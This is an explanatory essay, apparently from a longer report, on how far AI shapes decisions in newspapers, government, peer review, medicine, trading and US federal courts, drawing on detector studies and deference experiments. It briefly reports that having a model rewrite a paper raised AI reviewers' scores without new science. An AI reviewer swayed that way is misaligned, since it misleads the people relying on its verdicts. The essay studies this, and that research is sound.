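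Newspapers vary widely in how much AI-generated text they publish. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Pangram labelled 9.1% of 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates above 15%, while the rate at Hearst's papers was below 1%. Reporters everywhere can use the same chatbots, so editors' rules and budgets seem to matter a lot.

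The opinion pages are more relevant to decisions because some of the people who write for them make consequential ones. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles. The flagged authors included US senators, governors and chief executives. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that a year later Semafor checked a month of guest columns in the same three papers. Of the 310 columns, Pangram labelled 10 as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16% altogether. Some of that increase must come from leaving out the papers' own columnists. Still, people who run states and companies now let AI draft some of their public arguments, and they probably use it for other work too.

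### What companies tell investors

In March 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI informally checked several kinds of document for signs of AI use. According to Atkinson and O'Bryan, it found few in the filings that companies must make to the US securities regulator. Companies word these filings carefully because a mistake could land them in court. The signs were apparently clearer in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls and in clinical trial registry entries.

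Journalists at *Barron's* used a cruder method, counting one sentence pattern that chatbots overuse, "it's not X, it's Y". Fortune (2026) reported that the pattern had risen sharply and that they found it in 208 corporate documents from 2025. In one of these, an earnings call, the chief executive of Synopsys, a chip design software company, called engineering AI's future "not just a software challenge". The rise fits with growing AI use, but people also pick up phrases from what they read, and executives presumably read a lot of AI text now.

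Financial analysts' reports bear more directly on decisions, because investors trade on them. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Pangram on 32,516 such reports from 2023 and 2024 and flagged 105 of them, or 0.3%, as containing AI text. One independent evaluation found that Pangram wrongly flags 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, about 26 of the 105 would be false alarms.

That is far below the 16% to 24% for press releases in the same period. Pangram misses some AI text, which explains part of the gap, but it would have had to miss nearly all of it to explain the whole gap. Analysts probably used AI much less than press officers did, or rewrote its output. The data are two years old, though, and the web figures show that AI's share can change a lot in that time.

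### Ministers' statements and MPs' motions

British ministers use written statements to put government business on the record, and many of these statements announce decisions. (Others only report on events. One in the sample that Suvanto and colleagues studied describes an international meeting on whaling.) Swedish motions are proposals by members of parliament, so they come at an earlier stage and often lead to nothing. Suvanto and colleagues classified each text as a whole, then checked whether at least one of its paragraphs looked AI-written:

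| Texts | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK statements, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK statements, 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| UK statements, 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| UK statements, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions, 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Swedish motions, 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26 (to April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

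The earliest row for each country shows the false positive rate. In Sweden, most texts with any AI paragraph also look AI-written as a whole, but in Britain most don't, which would fit with British officials using AI for occasional passages. The comparison is shaky because the two classifiers were trained on different languages and on output from different models.

The UK jump in 2026 rests on few documents. At the usual rate of about 800 statements a year, 2.1% of four months' worth is five or six statements. Such texts were so rare in 2025 that chance would still not easily produce that many. Suvanto and colleagues trained the classifiers on text from recent models, so the classifiers may have missed more of what older models wrote in 2023 and 2024, which could make the growth look steeper than it was.

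Suvanto and colleagues searched every text for the names of popular models and for terms such as "chatbot" and "language model", read the matches, and found no disclosure of AI use in either country. The search could have missed a vaguer admission, such as a mention of "digital tools", but readers would have learned little from it.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global association of parliaments, tells its members to label AI-assisted documents and name the tool. The British government's framework recommends that officials label AI-generated content. Suvanto and colleagues call the lack of disclosure an egregious violation of such guidelines, though they acknowledge that none of them is binding. Some authors may not realise that the guidelines apply because they think of ChatGPT as a better spellchecker, and those who do realise have little to gain from being the first to disclose. Newspapers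 rarely disclose AI use either. A manual check of 200 flagged articles found only seven that did, and 186 of the 200 outlets had no public policy on AI use. An estimate based on disclosures alone would therefore be close to zero.

### Government documents in Washington and Beijing

Atkinson and O'Bryan's study comes closest to measuring AI use in the text of state decisions. They collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, published in 2021 and between 2024 and April 2026. They averaged the share of each document's text that Pangram flagged as AI-generated. An average of 10% could therefore mean that AI wrote all of one document in ten or a tenth of every document. These averages aren't comparable with the parliamentary figures.

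All ten sources were at or near zero in 2021. By 2026 the American sources averaged 5% and the Chinese ones 7%, with 95% ranges of 1% to 11% and 2% to 12%. The two countries are therefore too close to rank. The differences between sources are more informative:

| Source | Documents in 2026 | Text flagged | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, commentary in China's army newspaper | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
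| China's internet regulator (CAC) | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry, work briefings | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| Federal Register, the US government's official journal | 86 | 1% | 0–3% |
| Chinese State Council policy documents | 19 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Official commentary on Chinese policies | 100 | 1% | 0–2% |
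| Chinese ministries' policy documents | 65 | 0% | 0–1% |
| White House science office (OSTP) | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Only the first four sources show a statistically significant signal. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI text in the United States appears downstream of policy work, in essays and publicity, while in China it appears closer to the policy work itself. Their evidence for China comes from the internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, and the science ministry.

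The Chinese half of that argument is doubtful, because the regulator's figure pools eleven channels of its website, which carry news and commentary as well as rules. One document that Pangram flagged in full is an essay praising a new policy on digital services for foreign visitors. The science ministry's texts are briefings about its activities. The sources that consist of actual policy documents, from the State Council and the ministries, are at 0% to 1%, much like the Federal Register. In both countries, then, AI text appears in writing about policy but is nearly absent from the policy documents themselves.

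AI could still have influenced the decisions, because officials write rules and notices in standard legal language and would probably reword a chatbot's advice to match. Pangram did flag about half of an April 2026 notice in which the US health department made its chief information officer's unit a separate office, but AI may only have helped describe the new structure.

Some of the zeros are weak evidence. If AI wrote one in five of the White House science office's releases, a random sample of five would contain none written by AI about a third of the time. The Federal Register sample of 86 documents is better evidence, although it includes only documents that mention AI. The detector was made by Pangram, which part-funded the study, and its accuracy in Chinese has had little independent testing.

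### Peer review

A referee's report is the closest thing to a decision that anyone has measured on a large scale. At ICLR, a leading AI conference, each paper gets about four reports with scores, which senior committee members use to decide whether to accept it. Acceptance can change a researcher's career. The conference publishes all the reports and allows referees to write them with language models.

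Bradley Emi of Pangram tested the peer reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference and found that about a fifth looked fully AI-generated (*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, 2025). Naddaf reported in *Nature* that more than half showed some sign of AI use. Two years earlier, Liang and colleagues had estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences, including ICLR. The measures differ, but AI use in reviews very likely did increase.

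When AI writes a fifth of the reports, its text can be among the inputs to far more than a fifth of the decisions, because each decision draws on several reports. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) identified at least one fully AI-generated report, alongside at least one other report, for 8,015 of 19,490 papers. AI text was therefore among the inputs for at least 41% of the papers.

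The review scores offer some evidence on whether AI supplied the verdicts as well as the prose. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the average score from human reports is higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time. The average from AI-generated reports is higher for the accepted paper 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If AI had only tidied up the opinions of equally careful referees, the two kinds of report should predict acceptance about equally well.

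The gap could have other explanations. The human average usually rests on more reports per paper, which makes it steadier and probably gives it more weight in the decision. Referees who paste in AI text might also have judged carelessly anyway. I can't rule out these explanations, so the scores are only weak evidence that some referees also delegated the verdict to AI.

Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers assess 60 of the papers. A GPT model gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the human referees. If one of a paper's four referees submitted the GPT model's score instead of a typical human one, the paper's average would rise by about 0.75. The AI scores also correlated more with each other (0.49) than with the human scores (0.15), so two referees who consult chatbots provide less than two independent opinions. Authors can also exploit AI reviewing, since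 having a model rewrite a paper without adding new science raised its AI scores by 0.45 on average.

Bans on AI reviewing are hard to enforce. For its 2026 meeting, another conference, ICML, barred some referees from any use of language models, and those referees explicitly agreed. The organisers put watermarks in the papers' PDF files to detect AI use, and caught violations in about 1% of all reviews. They rejected 497 papers as a result. The true number of violations is probably higher, since referees can avoid the watermark by copying out the text instead of uploading the file.

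### Verdicts that stay in private files

Research funding works much like peer review, in that experts' reports inform a panel's decision, but funders generally keep those reports confidential. Researchers instead study the summaries of winning proposals, which funders publish. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, examined 221,425 of these summaries from two American agencies and one British agency. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) also drew on confidential summaries of submitted proposals, and found that applicants split into a group that largely avoids AI and another that uses it substantially. Both studies concern applicants rather than the people who decide which proposals to fund.

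*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses language models to score proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick look. If both experts also judge a proposal weak, La Caixa rejects it without a full review. This formal automation is public. A referee for another funder who pastes a proposal into ChatGPT and submits the reply may affect the outcome just as much, but only the funder could check the report for AI text.

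The same goes for performance reviews, dismissal letters, loan refusals and benefit decisions. Employers, banks and agencies hold these documents, so outsiders can't run a detector on them. Planning rulings are more promising, because British councils publish them along with the officers' reports.

Peer review may be a better guide to the private documents than the Federal Register. Several offices and often a lawyer check an official notice before it is published. A manager writing a performance review is more like a conference referee, a busy person working alone on a text that few people will read closely. AI could therefore write a far larger share of these private documents than the 1% found in official notices. But ICLR's referees are AI researchers, who probably use chatbots more readily than most managers, so the 21% figure for their reviews may be too high for other people.

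## How often do people adopt what the AI proposes?

Unlike usage logs and text detectors, experiments can measure pass-through, which is how much more likely people are to choose an option because the AI recommended it. They show that people may agree with an AI far more often than it influences them.

Suppose recruiters have 200 similar candidates, and an assistant recommends interviewing 100 of them, picked at random, and rejecting the other 100. The recruiters interview 80 of the 100 it recommended and 60 of the 100 it advised against. The 80% agreement overstates the assistant's influence, because about 60 of those 80 candidates would have got an interview even if it had advised against them. The pass-through is the difference between the two interview rates, which is only 20 percentage points.

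The same recruiters followed only 40% of the advice to reject, so their agreement rate depends on what the assistant recommends. Random assignment also matters, because in ordinary records an assistant would mostly recommend the stronger candidates, many of whom recruiters would have preferred anyway.

### Puzzles with a sabotaged assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports three experiments on **cognitive surrender**, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across 9,593 trials, 1,372 participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

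In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a 2024 model) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

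The 79.8% figure covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. When the remaining puzzles are included, people followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where ChatGPT would have given one. Across all three experiments, people who consulted ChatGPT followed its wrong answers 73.2% of the time. Some of them would have made the same mistake without it, since people who worked alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right.

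Pass-through deals with that last problem. People with access to ChatGPT answered correctly 71.0% of the time when it was set to be right and 31.5% of the time when it was set to be wrong, a pass-through of 39.5 points. If the hidden setting made no difference when people didn't open the chat, the whole effect came from the roughly 54% of puzzles on which they did. The pass-through on those puzzles was then about 74 points, meaning that ChatGPT's answer determined the outcome on roughly three-quarters of them.

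These were puzzles with nothing at stake, and GPT-4o was wrong far more often than a normal assistant would be. Participants had little reason to suspect sabotage. A housing officer deciding a family's case might be more careful. But anyone can check the bat-and-ball answer in seconds, while checking the claims in a real memo may take hours. People with access to ChatGPT were also more confident in their answers (an average of 77%, versus 65% for those working alone), although about half of its advice was wrong.

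### Doctors who follow bad advice and ignore good advice

A trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* used a similar design with professionals. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers gave half of the physicians error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for the others. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

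Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter, reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The researchers put errors into only three of the six cases. If the other three were unaffected, the flawed advice lowered the average score on the cases that contained it by about 23 percentage points. Every participant had taken the course, and there was no untrained group to compare them with, so the trial doesn't establish Patel's conclusion that education can't solve the problem.

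In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, answered 736 multiple-choice questions between them before seeing any advice. They then saw an answer with citations from an AI assistant called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Here too, physicians agreed with CORA far more often than it visibly changed their answers. At least 78% of the final answers matched CORA's, but in 64% of cases the physician had already picked CORA's answer before seeing it. The physician visibly switched to CORA's answer in about 17% of cases. In 110 of these, the physician replaced a wrong answer with CORA's right one, and in the other 17, the physician gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong.

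That 17% is a minimum, because some physicians who agreed with CORA would have switched if it had disagreed. When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 58% of the time. If physicians would have switched at that rate on every question, the pass-through would be about 58 points. It is probably lower, because people who agree with an assistant are often answering an easy question and would be harder to persuade to change their answer.

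In the same study, when the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician kept a wrong answer 36% of the time.

An earlier trial found even less benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model on top of their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians must have overruled good answers. Others may never have received one, because they wrote their own prompts and could ask about only part of a case.

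Newer results are more favourable to combining physicians with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own view. But physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

### What makes people defer more, or less

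Experience helps people resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with made-up suggestions presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the results alongside those of Shaw and Nave.

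| Participants | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 71.0% | 31.5% | 40 points |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no reward | 68.5% | 30.7% | 38 points |
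| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, reward and feedback | 81.0% | 45.5% | 36 points |

The radiologists saw every suggestion, while the puzzle figures include people who never asked for one, so the two groups of rows aren't directly comparable. Experience made no real difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, more experienced readers did much better, though even the very experienced got fewer than half of the mammograms right.

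Senior people are not always experts in what they decide. A chief executive signs papers on tax, hiring and cybersecurity but can be an expert in only some of these, unlike a senior radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms. *Is AI making your managers stupid?* (Wilson, 2026) reports an Omni Calculator survey of 705 Americans who use AI for writing. Managers and executives were roughly twice as likely as entry-level staff to send a document specifically because AI had confirmed it was ready. So the people who sign the most important decisions may have more experience overall and still defer more to AI.

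Rewards and feedback made people more selective about following ChatGPT. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often. Overall accuracy improved by similar amounts whether ChatGPT was right or wrong, which is why the pass-through in the table hardly changes. Real decisions seldom come with such feedback. For example, a manager who turns down a good applicant on an assistant's advice will probably never learn that the advice was wrong.

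Time pressure barely changed how often people followed wrong answers (72% with 30 seconds per puzzle, 75% with no time limit). It mainly hurt people who rejected them. Across the three experiments, the share of people who rejected a wrong answer and then found the right one fell by about 12 points to 6%, while the share who rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points to 14%. A rushed official may therefore suspect that an assistant's answer is wrong but have no time to work out a better one.

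Wilson reports that a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University linked higher confidence in AI to less critical thinking, and higher self-confidence to more. The survey can't show which causes which. Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern in behaviour. People who trusted AI more consulted ChatGPT more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

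Explanations do not reliably keep people from adopting wrong AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

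Citations may have the same drawback. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians who thought none of its sources supported its answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. But a chatbot that attaches plausible references to a wrong answer seems likely to persuade more people than one that offers none.

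### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Laboratory participants know that someone is studying them. ChatGPT's outages give researchers a way to study people who don't.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that share trading drops when ChatGPT stops working. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the drop at roughly 6% of trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news, which gave investors something new to read and interpret.

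*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies small private investors during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. For each stock, the paper compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same minutes on the previous five trading days, which removes differences between stocks and times of day. Trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. The fall remained when the paper excluded days with company news or major economic announcements, so quiet news days don't explain it.

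The share of trades that ChatGPT decides could be higher or lower than 6%. It could be higher because some investors had asked their question before the outage began, switched to another chatbot, or went ahead alone but made a different trade. It could be lower because an investor who uses ChatGPT only to summarise company reports might wait for it to come back, then make the same trade as planned. Pass-through depends on how people's decisions change when the advice changes, which an outage doesn't show because it removes the advice altogether.

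During ChatGPT outages, investors seemed to disagree more about individual stocks, and prices across the market moved together less. A single common pattern accounted for 11.4% of the variation in returns during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. If ChatGPT had only saved people time, there would be no obvious reason for their trades to become less alike without it, so it probably influenced what they bought and sold. This is an inference from prices, made without access to anyone's prompts, replies or trading account.

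Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted several weeks in 2023, worked like a long outage. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts, and their reports contained less AI-generated text. News about the companies can't account for the difference, because both groups followed the same ones. But the Italians may just have worked more slowly without ChatGPT, and there is no way to tell from a missing forecast whether ChatGPT would have supplied the number or only the paragraph around it.

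An employer could run a cleaner test by giving an assistant to some offices at random. Suppose a council does this with its housing offices, and the refusal rate is 36% in offices with the assistant and 30% in the rest. The assistant would then have changed at least 6% of decisions. The real figure could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The assistant might have turned 16% of cases from approval to refusal and 10% from refusal to approval. To measure pass-through, the council would also have to vary what the assistant recommends.

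### When a decision looks like a chatbot's answer

Outsiders can rarely run such tests, so they sometimes compare a decision with what a chatbot would have proposed. The best-known example is the tariffs that the US government announced on 2 April 2025. For most countries with a large goods surplus with the United States, the government divided the US deficit with that country by US imports from it, then halved the result. If the United States bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the deficit would be 60% of imports and the tariff would be 30%. People soon found that several chatbots proposed much the same formula when asked for a simple way to set tariffs that would balance trade.

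This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula is so simple that officials could easily have come up with it themselves. Suppose that, before anyone noticed the match, there was a 20% chance that officials had taken the formula from a chatbot. Suppose also that a chatbot would propose it 80% of the time and officials working alone would choose it 40% of the time. The probability that it came from a chatbot is then

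(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33%

If officials working alone would have chosen it only 2% of the time, the same calculation gives 91%. The result therefore depends mostly on how likely people were to reach the answer without AI, and nobody has measured that in the tariff case. The people who tested the chatbots also already knew which formula they were looking for, and someone who tries enough prompts can get a chatbot to propose almost anything.

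Odd details are much better evidence that a claim came from an AI than sensible answers are. For example, Copilot gave West Midlands Police an invented football match, which nobody could have found in a list of fixtures. The match shows where the claim came from, but not whether it affected the ban.

Timing can also help distinguish adopting an AI's view from happening to share it. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that compared investors' trades with the view an AI model would take of the same companies. Small investors' trades began to follow the AI's view almost as soon as ChatGPT came out and stopped following it during outages, when a coincidental match would have continued.

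Short sellers, who bet on prices falling, had been trading in line with the AI's view for years before ChatGPT existed. The researchers think these professionals already had their own AI tools. They might also have read the same news and drawn the same conclusions. Either way, someone who saw only their trades from 2023 could have wrongly attributed the match to ChatGPT.

Researchers can also check a match by asking the people involved. *Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates how much hedge funds rely on generative AI and uses a survey of fund managers to validate the estimate. A similar check on government decisions would need officials willing to answer.

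### Why employees may delegate more than their employer wants

People might follow AI too readily because they are careless or gullible. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that they could also do so rationally, because using AI saves them work.

Gans starts from the observation that AI may answer one question perfectly and get a very similar one wrong, and that the user can't tell beforehand which will happen. He cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks and made them worse at others that looked similar. In Gans's mathematical model, the AI has exact answers at scattered points along a line of tasks and estimates the answers in between, so its error is largest in the middle of wide gaps between those points.

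Delegating a task to the AI is worth 1 minus a loss that grows with the AI's error and with the cost of mistakes. Not using the AI is worth 0. A user who can't see the gaps has to go by the average value of delegating, which is

1 − 1/R

where R measures how reliable the AI is relative to what is at stake. The employer wants staff to delegate when this value is at least zero, so when R is at least 1.

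The employee also takes into account *c*, the effort of doing the task without AI. They therefore delegate whenever the average value of delegating is above −*c*, which means whenever R is above 1/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 0.25, the cut-off is 0.8. If R is then 0.9, the employer loses 0.11 per delegated task on average, but the employee saves 0.25 of effort and so delegates. For any R between 0.8 and 1, the employee delegates work that the employer would rather they did themselves.

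This happens even though the employee in the model cares about the organisation's losses as much as the employer does. An employee who cared half as much about those losses would delegate whenever R was above 0.67. That seems closer to most workplaces, where an error may surface months later and someone else may have to deal with it.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the employer gains nothing from the effort saved. If a caseworker uses the spare hour to process another family's application, the employer may be happy to accept a few more errors. The model fits best where staff keep the saved time for themselves, or where the harm from a mistake far outweighs the value of an hour's work.

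Employers may also encourage too much delegation by misjudging the AI. Gans illustrates the mistake with a bridge that has spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that tests every topic equally can understate the AI's errors, because its weak areas cover more of the tasks that staff face. In the basic version of Gans's model, the average error on real tasks is twice the average error on the benchmark. An employer who relies on the benchmark might approve a tool that loses money in use, and employees who find it convenient would have little reason to complain.

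Gans also shows that making people check the AI's work is worthwhile if checking costs less than the losses it avoids, which is most likely when the AI is almost good enough to trust. But checking also takes effort, and it usually falls to the employee who delegated the work to save effort.

The model can also explain why people ignore good advice. An employee who saw an old version of the AI fail at tax questions may never ask a new version about tax, and so never learn that it has improved. People would then delegate less than the AI can handle in some areas and more than it can handle in others.

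If AI keeps improving relative to the stakes, R will pass 1 for more and more tasks. Employers and employees would then agree that the AI should do them, and over-delegation in Gans's sense would disappear. The AI decision share would keep rising, but with employers' approval.

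## What do the methods show when applied together to courts?

The US federal courts are a good place to compare the methods because judges give written reasons under their own names and the losing side can appeal. The results range from 0.1% to 62%, mostly because each method counts something different. Very few judges report that AI makes their decisions. AI probably affects more rulings through legal research, but none of the methods can link that research to the outcome of a case.

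### What judges report

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of these, about 62% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, and 22% used one weekly or daily. More of them had used the AI research tool in the legal database Westlaw (38%) than any other tool, and 29% had used ChatGPT, most of them rarely.

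When asked what they used AI for, 30% of judges chose legal research, 4.5% chose "inform decisions" and 1.8% chose "make decisions". Only 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions.

Since 110 judges answered that question, 1.8% is two people. The 95% interval is about 0.2% to 6.4%, which would be 4 to 110 judges nationwide. For "inform decisions", which five judges chose, the interval is about 1.5% to 10%. These are shares of judges rather than of rulings, and a judge who ticked "make decisions" may have let AI decide one scheduling dispute or a hundred motions.

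Nearly four in five judges did not reply to the survey. Bankruptcy judges replied more often than district judges and were also more likely to use AI weekly or daily (32% against 14%), which could have inflated the average. But weekly or daily use is still 22% after weighting each type of judge by how many there are. The low response rate would matter more if judges who rely on AI avoided the survey. If those who didn't reply were three times as likely to let AI make decisions as those who did, the overall figure would be 4.6% instead of 1.8%.

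Judges also had reasons to be guarded in their answers. The survey was confidential but not anonymous, since the researchers collected email addresses. It also went out soon after AI errors in two judges' rulings made the news. One respondent wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they had published an opinion with invented citations.

Some judges gave inconsistent answers. Of the 56 who said they didn't use AI in their work, 15 had just reported using one or more of the listed tools, including three who used one weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges may have made a mistake or thought they used the tools too rarely to mention. Either way, the general question missed users who were identified by asking about specific tools.

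### What happens in chambers

Judges employ law clerks, who research cases and draft rulings. The judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and 40% said that staff used it for legal research. But some wrote that they didn't know what their staff did, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss such use than to imagine it. About 20% of judges formally prohibit AI in chambers. One wrote that anyone caught using it would probably be fired, which gives clerks a strong reason not to disclose it. Another judge doesn't use AI but has a spouse who uses it and passes on the research.

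Legal research can determine a ruling because judges rely heavily on earlier cases. A tool that finds one line of precedent and misses another can change the result. One judge described using AI on broad, open-ended questions to find the right precedents. Another sometimes suggests using it in brainstorming sessions for a "first cut at the answer".

Using AI for "legal research" could easily account for more effective AI decisions than using it to "make decisions" does. If the 2% of judges who let AI make decisions do so in one ruling in ten, that is 0.2% of all rulings. If 40% of chambers use AI research in a quarter of their rulings, and different search results would have changed the outcome in one in twenty of those, that is 0.5%. Only the 2% and the 40% come from the survey, and the other figures are guesses.

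An experiment on judges could replace the guess of one in twenty. However, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review that covers bail, sentencing and parole, found substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice. That research mostly concerns formal risk-assessment tools, so we know even less about a clerk's chat with a general assistant.

### AI text in complaints and opinions

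*Pro Se Automation* looked for AI text in a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from 2019 to 2026. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the detector Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The pre-2023 rate is so low that false alarms explain almost none of the rise.

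Litigants and their lawyers write complaints, so the 18% doesn't measure how judges work. AI use by litigants could still affect rulings. Court filings and other docket entries from the first 180 days of cases brought by people without lawyers were 158% higher in 2025 than the average before AI, which gives busy chambers a reason to have an AI model summarise the paperwork. A judge may also adopt an argument that a litigant's chatbot wrote. AI would then have supplied the substance of the ruling even if nobody in chambers had used it. That is less worrying than a judge's private chat with an AI model, because the other side can see the argument and answer it.

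There seems to be no comparable study of judges' opinions. The March 2026 check by Epoch AI that Atkinson and O'Bryan cite also covered federal opinions, but it was informal. A proper study looks feasible, since many judges published opinions for years before ChatGPT and these could serve as a baseline. But a judge's style can also change when new clerks arrive. Opinions also quote the parties at length, so a detector could flag a litigant's AI text inside an opinion that a human wrote. And a clerk could ask a model to imitate the judge's earlier writing. Epoch AI tests detectors separately on this kind of imitation.

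Even a good detector's result for a single opinion is weak evidence. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 opinions, a detector that caught 70 of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag about 80, including about 10 that humans wrote. Each false accusation could damage a judge's reputation and unsettle a case. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend reporting aggregate trends instead of making confident claims about single documents.

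### The rulings that went wrong

In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors, which the judges later attributed to their staff's use of AI. Julien Neals issued one in a securities case in New Jersey. Henry Wingate issued the other in Mississippi, and far more is known about how that ruling was written.

On 20 July 2025 Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against DEI programmes in public schools and universities. In a letter asking for an explanation, Senator Grassley (2025) noted that the order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the law, and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the case. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search assistant, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that an early draft had gone out by mistake before the usual checks. He maintained that the errors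 did not affect the core legal reasoning or the judgment.

The plaintiffs' lawyer made the same point on appeal, saying that it was serious but "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). The sequence of events mostly supports him. When the state pointed out the errors, Wingate replaced the text but kept the result, and he later granted a longer-lasting injunction. If the invented facts had determined the outcome, correcting them should have changed it. But judges rarely reverse themselves within days, so Wingate's keeping the result is moderate evidence at best. The order was probably not an effective AI decision, even though AI helped write it.

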